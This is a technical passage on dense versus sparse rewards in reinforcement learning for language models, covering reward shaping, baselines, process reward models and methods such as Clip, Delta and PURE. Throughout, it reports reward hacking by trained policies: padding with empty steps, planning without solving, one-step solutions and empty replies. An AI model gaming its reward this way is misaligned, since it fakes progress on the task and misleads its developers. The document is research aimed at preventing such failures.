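A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information on average, and only 0.47 bits if the policy already succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Thinking Machines contrasts this fixed limit with a teacher's scores for each token, which can carry more information the longer the response is.

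However, a large enough collection of totals may contain almost as much usable information as step scores do. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show how to recover step rewards from totals alone. The same step occurs in many responses, combined with different steps each time, so a regression can estimate what it contributes. They prove a bound on the extra error from having only totals. The bound is proportional to H^1.5, where H is the number of steps, and shrinks with the square root of the number of responses. Going from 10 steps to 40 therefore multiplies the bound by 8, and bringing it back down takes 64 times as many responses.

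The proof also requires the data to cover every step the trained policy might take, in every context. This is demanding for language models because the context of a step is all the text before it. The last step and its context contain the whole response, so covering every step in every context is as hard as covering every response.

An experiment at Thinking Machines directly supports the claim about speed. Researchers there trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. With the teacher scoring each token, the copy reached the same performance in fewer than 10 updates. But the teacher had already found the strategy the copy was to learn, and the experiment was designed for the copy to match the teacher. It therefore shows how fast training with dense feedback can be,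 but not what would happen at that speed with an imperfect judge.

More scores do not necessarily mean faster progress, however. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute speed to reward variance, which is how widely the proxy's scores spread over the outputs the policy is likely to produce. They prove that when this variance is small, neither proxy nor gold reward can rise quickly, however accurate the proxy is. In their main experiment, with the proxies normalized to a common scale, variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in proxy reward during the first pass through the training prompts. A process reward model can therefore score every step and still produce very little variance, if it gives nearly every step a score of 0.9.

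The same experiment shows that speed and proxy quality are distinct. In the first couple of passes, training on a high-variance proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxy and sometimes fell. More accurate proxies also typically reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL, so accuracy affected the relationship between gold reward and KL as well as the speed of training.

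The assumption about errors is the most open to doubt of the four. Step judgments may be more accurate. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), one large judge supplied both kinds of label, and reward models trained on step labels selected better solutions. There are also more step labels, which might support a larger KL budget, though probably not a much larger one. Even if each of five step labels counted as a full comparison, the rule of Aouad and colleagues would add only log 5, or 1.6 nats, to the budget.

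The size of the errors may be the wrong thing to compare. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example with five possible outputs and two proxies, each off by at most 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. One proxy overrates bad outputs that are rare at first, and the gold reward rises to 0.67 before strong optimization brings it down to 0.40. The other overrates an output that is already common, and even a restricted form of optimization ends with a gold reward of 0.04 and a proxy reward of 0.87. A dense proxy with the same average error as a sparse one could therefore be safer or more dangerous, depending on which outputs it overrates and how easily the policy reaches them.

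The conclusion follows only in a limited sense. If the policy raises the proxy reward faster and the errors are equally large and equally easy to reach, the gold reward peaks after fewer updates but at the same KL and the same height. This is the same-curve hypothesis. A lower peak requires the stronger assumption that step scores introduce errors that are worse or easier to exploit.

### A test that would isolate density

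The cleanest test is to train two policies from the same starting point with the same algorithm, prompts and judge, giving one each step score as it comes and the other only the sum at the end. The judge is then equally accurate in both runs. The question-answering experiment by Wu and colleagues did not include this comparison.

To compare a step judge with a separate outcome judge, researchers would have to match the two judges' accuracy, measured on responses from the policies in training. Accuracy on standard test sets can mislead. One reward model that Razin and colleagues trained correctly ranked 76 per cent of the pairs in a standard dataset, but only 59 per cent of the pairs that the policy itself wrote.

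The rewards also need the same scale, because multiplying every reward by 5 multiplies the variance by 25. Summing the step scores equalizes the scale of the totals, but step-by-step credit might still produce larger updates. A third run can check for this by using the sparse reward with a learning rate that makes KL grow as fast as in the dense run. If its gold reward follows that of the dense run, a higher learning rate can reproduce the effect of denser feedback. Singh and colleagues used a similar control for a method of choosing training problems, and ordinary training with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of that method.

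The researchers have to keep taking the gold measure well past the peak, and they need repeated runs because the top of the curve is flat. Under the reinforcement learning formula, a policy at x times the peak distance has x(1 − log x) times the maximum gain, whatever the coefficients. In the original run from the table, the gold gain is within 5 per cent of its maximum from update 157 to update 298. Fitting a curve to all the checkpoints would locate the peak much better than picking the one with the highest gold score.

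The results should then show gold reward against updates, compute, KL and proxy reward, with one fixed proxy scoring both runs. If density changes only the speed, gold reward in the dense run will peak after fewer updates but at the same height, KL and proxy reward. If density makes the curve itself worse, the peak will be lower and at a smaller KL. A peak at a smaller KL but the same height and proxy reward would suggest that less of the dense run's KL came from changes that affect neither reward. That is an improvement, but it would look like earlier overoptimization to someone who checked only KL.

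## Spreading the same reward over more steps

For one family of dense rewards, theory largely predicts the result of such a comparison. These rewards change every response's total reward by the same amount, so the dense and sparse runs optimize the same objective. The standard way to build them is potential-based shaping, an older reinforcement learning technique.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, started from a function Φ, the potential, that gives every state a number. For a language model the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the potential might be an estimate of the chance that this text leads to a right answer. Each time the policy moves from a state s to the next state s′, it receives an extra reward of

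F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The theorem holds for any potential, however inaccurate, so the extra rewards never change which policies are optimal.

Ng and colleagues worked through the equations that define an optimal policy, but for a task that ends there is a shorter proof, which Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, sets out. Suppose a response passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. Its extra rewards, discounted and added up, are

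[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The starting potential Φ(s₀) depends only on the prompt, which the policy doesn't choose. If the final potential is zero, shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from the total reward of every response to a prompt, which preserves both the ranking of those responses and the full ranking of policies.

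Shaping can change which ending the learner prefers if the final potential is not zero. Grześ describes a task with two endings, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the shaped rewards for reaching them are 110 and 1,000 (each minus the same earlier potential), so the learner prefers the worthless ending. Setting both final potentials to zero fixes this, because the last step then subtracts whatever potential the policy has built up. The potential must be zero in every state where an episode stops, including when it stops at a time limit. For a language model, this includes reaching the token limit, and a developer who forgets to set the potential to zero there rewards promising work that never reaches an answer.

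The earlier estimates for the pencil problem start at 0.5. With them, the wrong solution receives 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.8 and a final −1 from the outcome reward, for a total of −1.5. If the correct three-step solution passes through potentials of 0.7 and 0.9, it receives 0.2, 0.2 and finally 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, for a total of 0.5. Both totals are 0.5 lower than before, and the gap between them is still 2.

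Some methods drop the outcome reward and reward only the differences between successive potentials, with the outcome score as the last potential. This is equivalent, because the reward at the last step is the outcome score minus the previous potential either way. The toxicity rewards of Wu and colleagues had this form, and the Delta method for process reward models relies on the same cancellation.

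### Paying for progress without charging for retreat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) showed what can happen when the extra rewards don't cancel. They were training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and in their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalize it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the half of each circle where it approached the goal and losing none on the other half.

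In a smaller example, every move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1 point, and an agent with unlimited time does better by never reaching the goal. A bonus based on a potential that rises by 3 with each move towards the goal would also subtract 3 points for each move away. A round trip would then lose 2 points, the same as with no bonus.

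Language models that write reward functions make the same mistake. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write extra rewards for agents in small grid worlds, where a typical task was to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles collecting the bonus and solved the task only about 5 per cent of the time. Agents with no extra reward solved it 2.3 per cent of the time, and agents with hand-written bonuses solved it 100 per cent of the time. In an easier world with lava to avoid, though, the model's first attempts at a reward function cut average success from 64 to 38 per cent.

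Wang and colleagues point out that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or delays in finishing. A single bonus for a milestone, such as picking up the key, can't pile up, but it can still change which route the agent prefers. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that potential differences are the only safe form of extra reward unless the designer knows more about the environment. For any other kind (apart from rescaling the original reward), there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy optimal.

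### The guarantee covers the proxy, flaws included

Shaping preserves the optimum of whatever reward it starts from, so it can't repair a flawed proxy, but it doesn't add a new flaw either. For example, a proxy that overvalues length might give a padded summary 3 points and a better, shorter one 2. Shaping might lower both scores by half a point, which would leave the padded summary ahead.

The theorem is about optimal policies, and overoptimization begins long before training gets there, so the optimum alone doesn't settle where the peak falls. With a KL penalty, however, the argument extends to the whole curve. For a penalty of weight λ, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

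(its probability under the starting policy) · e^(reward/λ)

Subtracting the same constant from every reward multiplies all these values by the same factor, which cancels when they are scaled to sum to one. Shaping therefore doesn't change the best policy at any penalty weight. As the penalty weakens, the gold reward of these policies peaks at the same height and the same KL divergence as it would without shaping. The same-curve hypothesis holds exactly for these policies, but real training only approximates them.

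Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, come close to testing whether the cancellation matters or only the density does. They trained simulated robot arms to open drawers, press buttons and operate a kitchen. The true reward was sparse, giving 1 for each step after the object had reached its target position. A small vision-language model chose which of two images showed a state nearer to the goal, and a second model learned a score from those choices. In some runs they added the score directly to the true reward, and in others they used it as a potential. Both versions gave feedback at every step.

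Adding the score directly helped on some tasks but interfered with learning on three of the five main ones, where wrong labels had created unintended incentives. Using the score as a potential sped up learning on all five. On two further tasks, where the vision-language model did no better than chance, the runs with the added score fell below the sparse baseline, but the runs with the potential didn't. When Müller and Kudenko replaced the labels with ones that were always wrong, the agents did worse than the sparse baseline early on but still learned the task.

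All these results measure true task reward, not just a proxy. They suggest that flawed step scores do harm by changing the total reward, and that density alone is fairly harmless. Singh and colleagues saw the same contrast in language models, where a process reward model ruined training when used as a reward but had no noticeable effect when used as a baseline. But Müller and Kudenko shaped the true reward. They describe their method as inherently resilient to reward hacking, which holds only because the underlying sparse reward had no flaws to exploit.

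### Shaping as a baseline

Shaping and baselines turn out to be the same device when there is no discounting. Let G be the reward still to come after a policy has chosen a token in state s. With a final potential of zero, the extra rewards from s onwards add up to −Φ(s), so shaping changes G to G − Φ(s). A policy-gradient method, the family to which PPO and GRPO belong, adjusts the weights in the direction

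∇log π(a|s) · G

where π(a|s) is the probability of token a. Shaping adds the term −∇log π(a|s) · Φ(s). Since π · ∇log π equals ∇π, the average of this term over the tokens the policy might choose is

−Φ(s) · Σ ∇π(a|s) = −Φ(s) · ∇(Σ π(a|s)) = −Φ(s) · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The expected update is therefore the same with shaping as without it.

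Shaping does change the noise around that expected update, but it reduces the noise only if the potential is a reasonable forecast of the reward to come. If 80 per cent of continuations from some state succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, then without shaping the factor that multiplies the gradient is G, and its average square is 0.8. With a potential of 0.8, the factor is 0.2 after a success and −0.8 after a failure, and its average square drops to 0.16. With a badly chosen potential of −1, the average square rises to 3.4.

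PPO's second network, the value network, already provides such a forecast. Ng and colleagues noted that shaping lowers the expected return from every state by Φ(s) under any policy. A perfect value network would learn this shift, and PPO would cancel it by subtracting the value estimate, so every token would have the same advantage as in the sparse run. Shaping can therefore help PPO only while the value network is inaccurate.

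Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a similar result for methods that learn a value for each action. If a learner without shaping starts with the potential added to its initial values, it makes the same updates throughout as a learner with shaping. The potential therefore changes where learning starts without changing the goal.

A shaped run moves in the same average direction as a sparse one, with less random movement. Developers can then use larger updates or fewer samples, and the gold reward peaks after fewer updates. The peak may also come at a slightly smaller KL, because random drift adds KL without adding reward.

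### Where the equivalence breaks

Clipping is one of several ways practical training algorithms depart from this derivation. PPO makes several updates from each batch of responses. When a token's advantage is positive, PPO stops raising the token's probability once it has grown by more than a set fraction, often 20 per cent. Suppose earlier updates have raised a token's probability by 25 per cent, and the response fails, with a reward of 0. Without a baseline, the token's probability doesn't change. With a potential of 0.8, the factor is −0.8, and the update lowers the probability because clipping doesn't block it. If the response succeeds, clipping blocks the update in both cases. As a result, the shaping term no longer averages to zero, except on the first update from each batch, before any probability has changed.

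Discounting is harmless as long as the extra reward uses the same γ as the training algorithm. If a developer adds the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while training with γ = 0.99, the agent gets the correct shaping reward plus a bonus of 0.01 · Φ(s′) at every step. Over 100 steps in states with a potential of 0.8, these bonuses add up to about 0.5 after discounting. This is a small-scale version of the bicycle problem, because it rewards the agent for staying in states with high potential.

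If GRPO compares responses only by their total rewards, shaping has no effect, because every total shifts by the same amount and subtracting the group's average removes the shift. Some versions of GRPO score the steps separately and subtract the group's average step reward from each step's reward. The shift then doesn't cancel whenever responses differ in length. If the average step reward is 0.1, a five-step solution loses 0.5 and a three-step solution loses 0.3, so the shorter one gains an advantage unrelated to its quality.

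Potentials learned from data are always approximate, but inaccuracy by itself only affects the noise. The potential can even change during training. But it must depend only on the current state, and the value used at the end of one step must also be used at the start of the next. If the two steps use separate estimates, the difference between them stays in the total reward.

### Redistributing a reward model's score

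The attention method of Chan and colleagues shows why dependence on the state matters. They prove that their redistribution is potential-based, where the potential is the final score times the share of attention on the tokens so far. But this potential is not a function of the state, because both the final score and the attention weights come from the finished response. The same opening can have different potentials depending on how well the response ends.

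Spreading the reward preserves each response's total and the ranking of whole responses, but it biases how training assigns credit. Policy-gradient methods credit a token only with the rewards that come after it, on the assumption that the token can't affect earlier ones. Here it can, because making the response longer reduces every token's share. Suppose a policy has written nine tokens and can either stop at the tenth or go on to the twentieth, and either response would score 1, spread evenly over its tokens. If it stops, the tenth token is credited with 0.1. If it goes on, the tenth token is credited with its own share and those of the ten tokens after it, a total of 0.55. Training therefore reinforces going on more than five times as strongly, although the proxy scores both responses equally. If both scored −1, training would favour stopping. Real attention weights are less even than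 this, but that doesn't remove the bias.

The method nevertheless worked well in Chan and colleagues' experiments. When GPT-2 was trained to write positive film reviews, the dense runs matched the sparse runs' best proxy reward in fewer than half as many steps. They also had a higher proxy reward at almost every KL divergence. A 7-billion-parameter assistant averaged a reward of 6.55 during training with the method, compared with 5.78 with the sparse reward. Spreading the score evenly over the tokens gave 6.44, so most of the gain did not depend on information about which tokens mattered.

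A likely reason is that PPO usually shrinks a reward as it passes it back through the response, often by 5 per cent per token, and relies on the value network to make up the difference. At that rate, a token 100 tokens before the reward directly receives 0.6 per cent of it. If the value network is poor, a reward at the end does very little to train the choice of early tokens, and spreading it out, even arbitrarily, puts some of it closer to them. This also fits the results on longer film reviews, where the sparse runs often collapsed and the dense ones stayed stable.

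The only check beyond the proxy was a language-model judge, which preferred the dense-trained assistant's answers to the sparse-trained one's 69 per cent of the time. Chan and colleagues saw no extra overoptimization but add that they "have not explored this fully". One comparison per model shows that the denser run hadn't yet fallen behind, but it can't show where answer quality peaks.

In *RED*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) use a potential that really is a function of the state. They run the reward model on every partial response and reward each token with the resulting change in score. The rewards add up to the score of the full response minus the score of the bare prompt. At any point, the reward still to come is the final score minus the current score, so the current score serves as the baseline. Reward models are trained on complete responses, so these partial scores may predict the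 final score poorly, but by the argument above this only adds noise. When the researchers added random errors to the token rewards and corrected the total at the last token, training still worked better than with the sparse reward. The theory predicts this because such errors only add noise to the baseline.

They ran PPO with and without this redistribution on two tasks and three base models. In place of the gold reward, GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before reinforcement learning.

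| Task | Base model | Proxy score, sparse | Proxy score, RED | GPT-4 wins minus losses, sparse | GPT-4 wins minus losses, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | LLaMA | 1.455 | 3.475 | +2 | +39 |
| Questions | LLaMA3 | 3.965 | 5.625 | +12.5 | +13 |
| Questions | Qwen2.5 | 4.155 | 4.504 | +6.5 | +5 |
| Summaries | LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.222 | +15 | +33 |
| Summaries | LLaMA3 | 1.883 | 1.986 | +59.5 | +57 |
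| Summaries | Qwen2.5 | 0.623 | 1.668 | +31 | +44 |

(The last two columns are in percentage points.) The proxy score rose in all six cases. Quality as judged by GPT-4 improved clearly in three and hardly changed in the others. All the percentages are multiples of a half, which suggests about 200 comparisons each, so changes of two or three points mean little. The LLaMA3 question-answering runs are the most suggestive, because the proxy score rose by 1.66 points with no visible gain in quality. This would be expected if the policy had moved further along the flat top of its curve. But the researchers report neither KL divergences nor intermediate checkpoints, so a changed curve would fit the results equally well.

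Li and colleagues also found that the attention method did worse than plain PPO. On questions with LLaMA3, the proxy score fell from 3.965 to 2.482, and GPT-4 preferred the original model's responses more often than not. The researchers suspect that attention weights don't accurately reflect which tokens earned the score. Another possible cause is the bias in how training assigns credit. With RLOO, an algorithm that compares whole responses much as GRPO does, RED raised the proxy score on summaries only from 0.202 to 0.205. If RLOO uses only total rewards, RED should have made no difference.

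### Does density speed up learning?

If shaping only removes noise, spreading a reward should help only modestly when training already has a good baseline. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found roughly this on a humanoid robot, where training converged only marginally faster with potential-based rewards than with ordinary shaping rewards. The main benefit of the potential-based rewards was that training tolerated a wider range of reward scales.

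Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found a much larger speed-up in *Rewarding Progress*, where they trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They rewarded each step by how much it changed the chance that a separate policy, the prover, would reach the right answer from there, and added this to the outcome reward. The models matched the accuracy of outcome-only training with a fifth to a sixth of the samples and ended more than 7 points higher. Accuracy on test problems is a gold measure here, so the speed-up is not confined to a proxy.

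This step reward is a potential difference, where the potential is the prover's chance of success. The step rewards for a whole solution add up to the outcome minus a constant. If training credited each step with all the progress that followed it, the expected update would point in the same direction as with the outcome reward alone. But Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress, so a step that helps the prover is reinforced even if the solution later goes wrong, and the prover's abilities influence what the policy learns. They note that the benefit disappears when the policy serves as its own prover, because the update is equivalent to that of outcome-only training. The feedback would be just as dense, so the speed-up must come from what the prover adds.

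The choice of prover matters a lot. A very strong prover can solve the problem from almost any step, so its success rate barely differs between useful and useless steps. When the researchers rewarded steps by a strong prover's chance of success, instead of the change in that chance, the policy learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. A strong prover is just as likely to solve a restated problem, so every restatement earned a high score. The best prover for both models was the 2-billion-parameter one, which the trained policies soon outperformed.

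The argument that a teacher's token scores carry more bits than a single verdict has a similar limit. Thinking Machines compares learning from token scores to learning chess from a coach who grades every move, and learning from a single verdict to learning chess from game results alone. The guide also cites figures from Qwen3's developers, who started with a model that scored 55.0 per cent on a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU hours, while training on a teacher's token scores raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800.

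These extra bits come from the teacher. Redistributing a single score adds none, so the argument gives no reason to expect redistribution to speed up learning. Not every bit from a teacher is useful, either. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) found substantial noise in the teacher's scores, because the teacher is scoring text it would not have written, and attributes most of the improvement to suppressing improbable tokens. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, recommend using sparse and dense rewards for different purposes. They find sparse rewards most useful for models that can explore and discover better behaviour, and dense teacher scores better suited to compressing that behaviour into a smaller model.

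Jia, Rakhlin and Xie challenge the premise by proving that, under a coverage condition, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps H. They also prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward, which is consistent with the cancellation in the prover's case.

"Up to polynomial factors" rules out a gap that grows exponentially with the number of steps, H, but the gap can still be enormous in practice. With 40 steps, 2^H is about a trillion, while H³ is 64,000. Keeping the error in their bound constant may take H³ times as many responses. For ten-step solutions, outcome rewards could therefore need a thousand times as much data as step rewards, or no more at all, without contradicting the theorem. The fivefold or sixfold saving that Setlur and colleagues measured is also consistent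 with it. The theorem concerns how much data a suitable method needs, not how many updates PPO takes to use it.

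## Adding step scores changes what is optimized

Shaping rewards cancel over a whole response, so they don't change the objective, but the scores of a process reward model usually don't cancel. If each step scores between 0 and 1 and training adds up the scores, every extra step raises the return, whether or not it helps solve the problem. The policy can therefore increase the return by writing more steps as well as by writing steps that score higher.

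Suppose a correct answer earns 5 points and each step's score is added to that. A correct solution with ten steps, each scored 0.95, has a return of 9.5 + 5 = 14.5. A second solution makes a mistake in one of its first ten steps. That step scores 0.1 and the other nine score 0.95, for a total of 8.65, and the solution earns no success reward. It then continues for ninety more steps that each contain only a word like "done" or "ready", and the judge scores each of them 0.2. These steps add 18 points, so the wrong solution's return is 26.65, and thirty of them would have been enough to beat the correct solution.

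The judge in this example is fairly good. It gives the mistake its lowest score and ranks every empty step far below every sound one. The problem is the zero point of its scale. Adding a constant to every score is harmless when a reward model scores whole responses, but adding a constant c to every step score adds c·n to a response with n steps. If we subtract 0.5 from every step score, the correct solution wins by 9.5 to −23.35. If we subtract 1, every step lowers the total, which favours writing as few steps as possible. The zero point can therefore decide whether training favours long or short responses, yet developers seldom choose it with length in mind.

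### Empty steps in a mathematics model

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), a Tsinghua University team unrelated to the scaling-law study, saw this happen in training. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, they used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with each of three rewards. The first was a success reward for the right answer. The second added an outcome reward model's estimate of whether the answer was right, and the third instead added a process reward model's score for every step. The success reward had five times the weight of the learned scores.

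The training labels for the process reward model came from a larger model's attempts to finish each partial solution. It made eight attempts, and the latest step was labelled correct if any of them reached the right answer. The label therefore measures whether the solution can still succeed, so a step that adds nothing to sound earlier work can also be labelled correct.

Adding the outcome model barely changed accuracy on the MATH test set, which was 30.57 per cent, compared with 30.58 with the success reward alone. The responses were also similar in length. With the process model, solutions grew longer and split into more and more steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. After the first of five passes through the training problems, accuracy was 11.16 per cent, down from 24.90 per cent before training. One response began by naming the stages of a solution, such as "Establish formula"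 (0.96) and "Solve" (0.93), and later produced steps like "ready" (0.12) and "nothing" (0.13). Its return was 146.42, so it must have had at least 142 steps, since no step can earn more than 1 and a right answer adds 5.

A variant that normalized the step scores showed the rise and fall more clearly. Its accuracy fell from 29.66 per cent after the second pass to 12.36 per cent after the fifth.

These runs are a poor test of density, because the outcome model could add at most 1 point to a response, while the process model added more than a hundred. Giving the sum of the same step scores once at the end would have left the policy with the same objective and the same reason to pad its responses. The paper also doesn't compare the runs at equal KL. But it is unlikely that the step scores only sped up the overoptimization that the outcome reward alone would have caused, since accuracy fell below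 its starting level within one pass while the success reward was still part of the return.

### Clip and Delta

Gao, Xu and colleagues tried two repairs, both of which put a ceiling on the return. With r_k for the judge's score on step k, the first, Clip, replaces each score with

min(r_k − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. No step can now earn more than zero, so adding steps never helps. With η = 0.9, the sound steps in the example earn 0, the mistake loses 0.8, and each empty step loses 0.7, so the padding loses 63 points. The drawback is that a step the judge doubts loses points while leaving it out loses none. Clip therefore relies on the success reward to keep the policy from skipping difficult steps.

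Delta subtracts from each step's score the score of the step after it. In a solution with K steps, the rewards are

- r_k − r_(k+1) for the steps before the second-to-last
- r_(K−1) for the second-to-last step
- 0 for the last step, where the success reward takes over

Added up, they give

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r_(K−2) − r_(K−1)) + r_(K−1) = r₁

All the scores except the first cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so the return is the success reward plus at most 1 point, regardless of the number of steps.

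Delta differs slightly from shaping, though. Its extra rewards from step k onwards add up to r_k, the step's own score, whereas in shaping that total doesn't depend on step k. Training with Delta therefore still reinforces steps the judge scores highly, so the method does more than change the noise.

As a side effect, training slightly favours adding another step over finishing, which the paper doesn't discuss. This happens because an intermediate step is credited with its own step score, while the last step gets none. In the total reward, a lower reward for the previous step cancels this gain, but training ignores earlier rewards when it credits a step. The attention-based method of Chan and colleagues has the same flaw. With Delta, the bias is worth at most 1 point, compared with 5 for a right answer, and training stayed stable.

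Clip alone ended at 30.30 per cent accuracy on MATH, Delta alone at 30.68 and the two together at 31.44. The combination's 0.86-point gain over the success reward could easily be chance on a test of 5,000 problems. The stronger evidence is that in all six models the researchers trained, the combination raised accuracy on sampled answers by 0.4 to 1.8 points more than the success reward did. The process reward model, which had ruined training, became mildly useful once its scores could no longer accumulate.

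Two simpler repairs, a fixed penalty per step and division by the number of steps, did worse in the team's checks on artificial solutions. Both ranked a correct solution below a padded version that repeated its last sentence enough times.

### Scoring a response by its worst step

Developers who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions often judge each solution by its lowest step score, whereas reinforcement learning normally adds the scores up. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame this mismatch for the failures in training. Their method, PURE, maximizes the expected value of

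min(r₁, r₂, …, r_n)

PURE credits every step up to and including the worst one with the worst step's score, and credits later steps with nothing. To get this result from ordinary training code, the researchers reweight the scores before adding them:

r_i* = r_i · e^(−r_i/T) / Σ_j e^(−r_j/T)

A lower temperature T puts more weight on the lowest score. With the researchers' choice of T = 0.1, five steps with scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.95, 0.1 and 0.9 would total 0.10. With T = 1, they would total 0.62, closer to their average of 0.76. Padding still helps a little because the formula only approximates the minimum. With T = 0.1, adding ninety steps that each score 0.9 would raise the total from 0.10 to 0.12.

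The next table applies each rule to the earlier example, including the 5 points for a right answer. The last column pads the wrong solution with ninety harmless restatements, each scored 0.95, instead of with empty steps.

| Rule | Correct, 10 steps | Wrong, 10 steps | Wrong, plus 90 empty steps | Wrong, plus 90 restatements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 14.50 | 8.65 | 26.65 | 94.15 |
| Average | 5.95 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
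| Clip (η = 0.9) | 5.00 | −0.80 | −63.80 | −0.80 |
| Delta | 5.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Exact minimum | 5.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

(The Delta row assumes that the mistake isn't in the first step.) Only the sum ranks a wrong solution above the correct one. The average still rewards the policy for padding a wrong solution if the padding scores well.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, with the same process reward model under both rules. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30 per cent, compared with 39.5 before training. Mixing in rewards for verified answers didn't prevent the collapse. With the minimum rule, training was stable for more than 200 steps. The best checkpoint averaged 49.3 per cent, slightly above the 48.3 per cent from rewarding only verified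 answers. On one of the benchmarks, runs with process rewards needed about 30 per cent as many steps to match the accuracy of the run with verified answers.

The minimum rule delayed reward hacking but didn't stop it. At training step 270, the process reward rose while the share of right answers dropped sharply, and the same thing happened in every experiment that relied on the process reward model alone. Changing the rule moved the failure from training step 25 to 270, though the same model scored every reasoning step in both runs.

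Verified answers helped much more with the minimum rule than with the sum. Training used correct answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems and only process rewards for the rest. It was then about as stable as with verified answers throughout, and average accuracy rose to 53.3 per cent. Most of that gain came from one benchmark of 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60 to 82.5 per cent. The average on the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. On the two other base models, accuracy was 2 and 3 points higher with the mixture than with process rewards alone.

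Training on the mixture still collapsed at step 365 in a run on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B with the process rewards doubled. The answer checker had begun to pass long, highly repetitive responses, and the policy learned to produce them within five updates.

### What the policy did instead

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking:

- **Planning without solving.** The judge scored general remarks about how to approach a problem higher than actual calculations, which can be wrong. Summing made these remarks more probable and the calculations less so, until the model listed what one might do and never did it. The minimum rule avoids this, because a wrong calculation lowers the credit of the planning that led to it.
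- **One giant step.** This happened when the researchers subtracted the average step reward of other responses from each step's reward, which favours responses with fewer steps, as in some versions of GRPO. The model learned to avoid the blank lines that separate steps and wrote the whole solution as one. Using a baseline per token instead of per step fixed the problem.
- **No solution at all.** The model answered "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or wrote nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so when it scores an opening remark it doesn't know that no solution will follow. This was the most common failure under the minimum rule, and the researchers consider it unavoidable with judges of this type.

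Taking the minimum makes the last failure more likely because it favors shorter responses, the opposite of the sum's length bias. An additional step can lower the minimum but never raise it. If step scores were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected minimum of n steps would be 1/(n + 1), or 0.5 for a single step and 0.09 for ten. Longer responses would then rarely outscore a polite remark with nothing to get wrong.

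### Each rule has its own loophole

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest pair of opposite failures. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a process reward model that writes out its reasons and a verdict for each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. In one version, 60 per cent of the reward came from the final verdict and 40 per cent from the share of steps judged correct. This reward can't exceed 1, which limits the gain from padding, but extra correct steps still raise it by diluting any wrong ones. One wrong step in 5 gives a share of 0.8, and one in 39 gives 0.97. The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. On a problem about number bases, it used 19 steps early in training and 39 later, and some steps only stated the obvious, such as that 17 in base b "represents a number in base b". Both solutions reached the right answer,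 but this version had the lowest test accuracy of the four ways of using the reward model that the paper compared.

Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the policy learned to put its entire solution into one step. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the division, because a single correct step earns 1 while each of ten correct steps earns 0.1. But the ten rewards still add up to 1, so division alone doesn't explain the single-step solutions. The method also subtracts the average step reward across all sampled solutions from each step's reward, which creates the same bias that produced the giant steps in the PURE experiments.

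The same kind of failure occurs in training reward models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to criticize two responses and then choose the better one. A correct choice earned 1 point, plus a bonus if the model's main criticisms resembled a person's. When they measured resemblance by recall (the share of the person's criticisms that the model also made), the model wrote far too many criticisms, because wrong ones didn't reduce the bonus.

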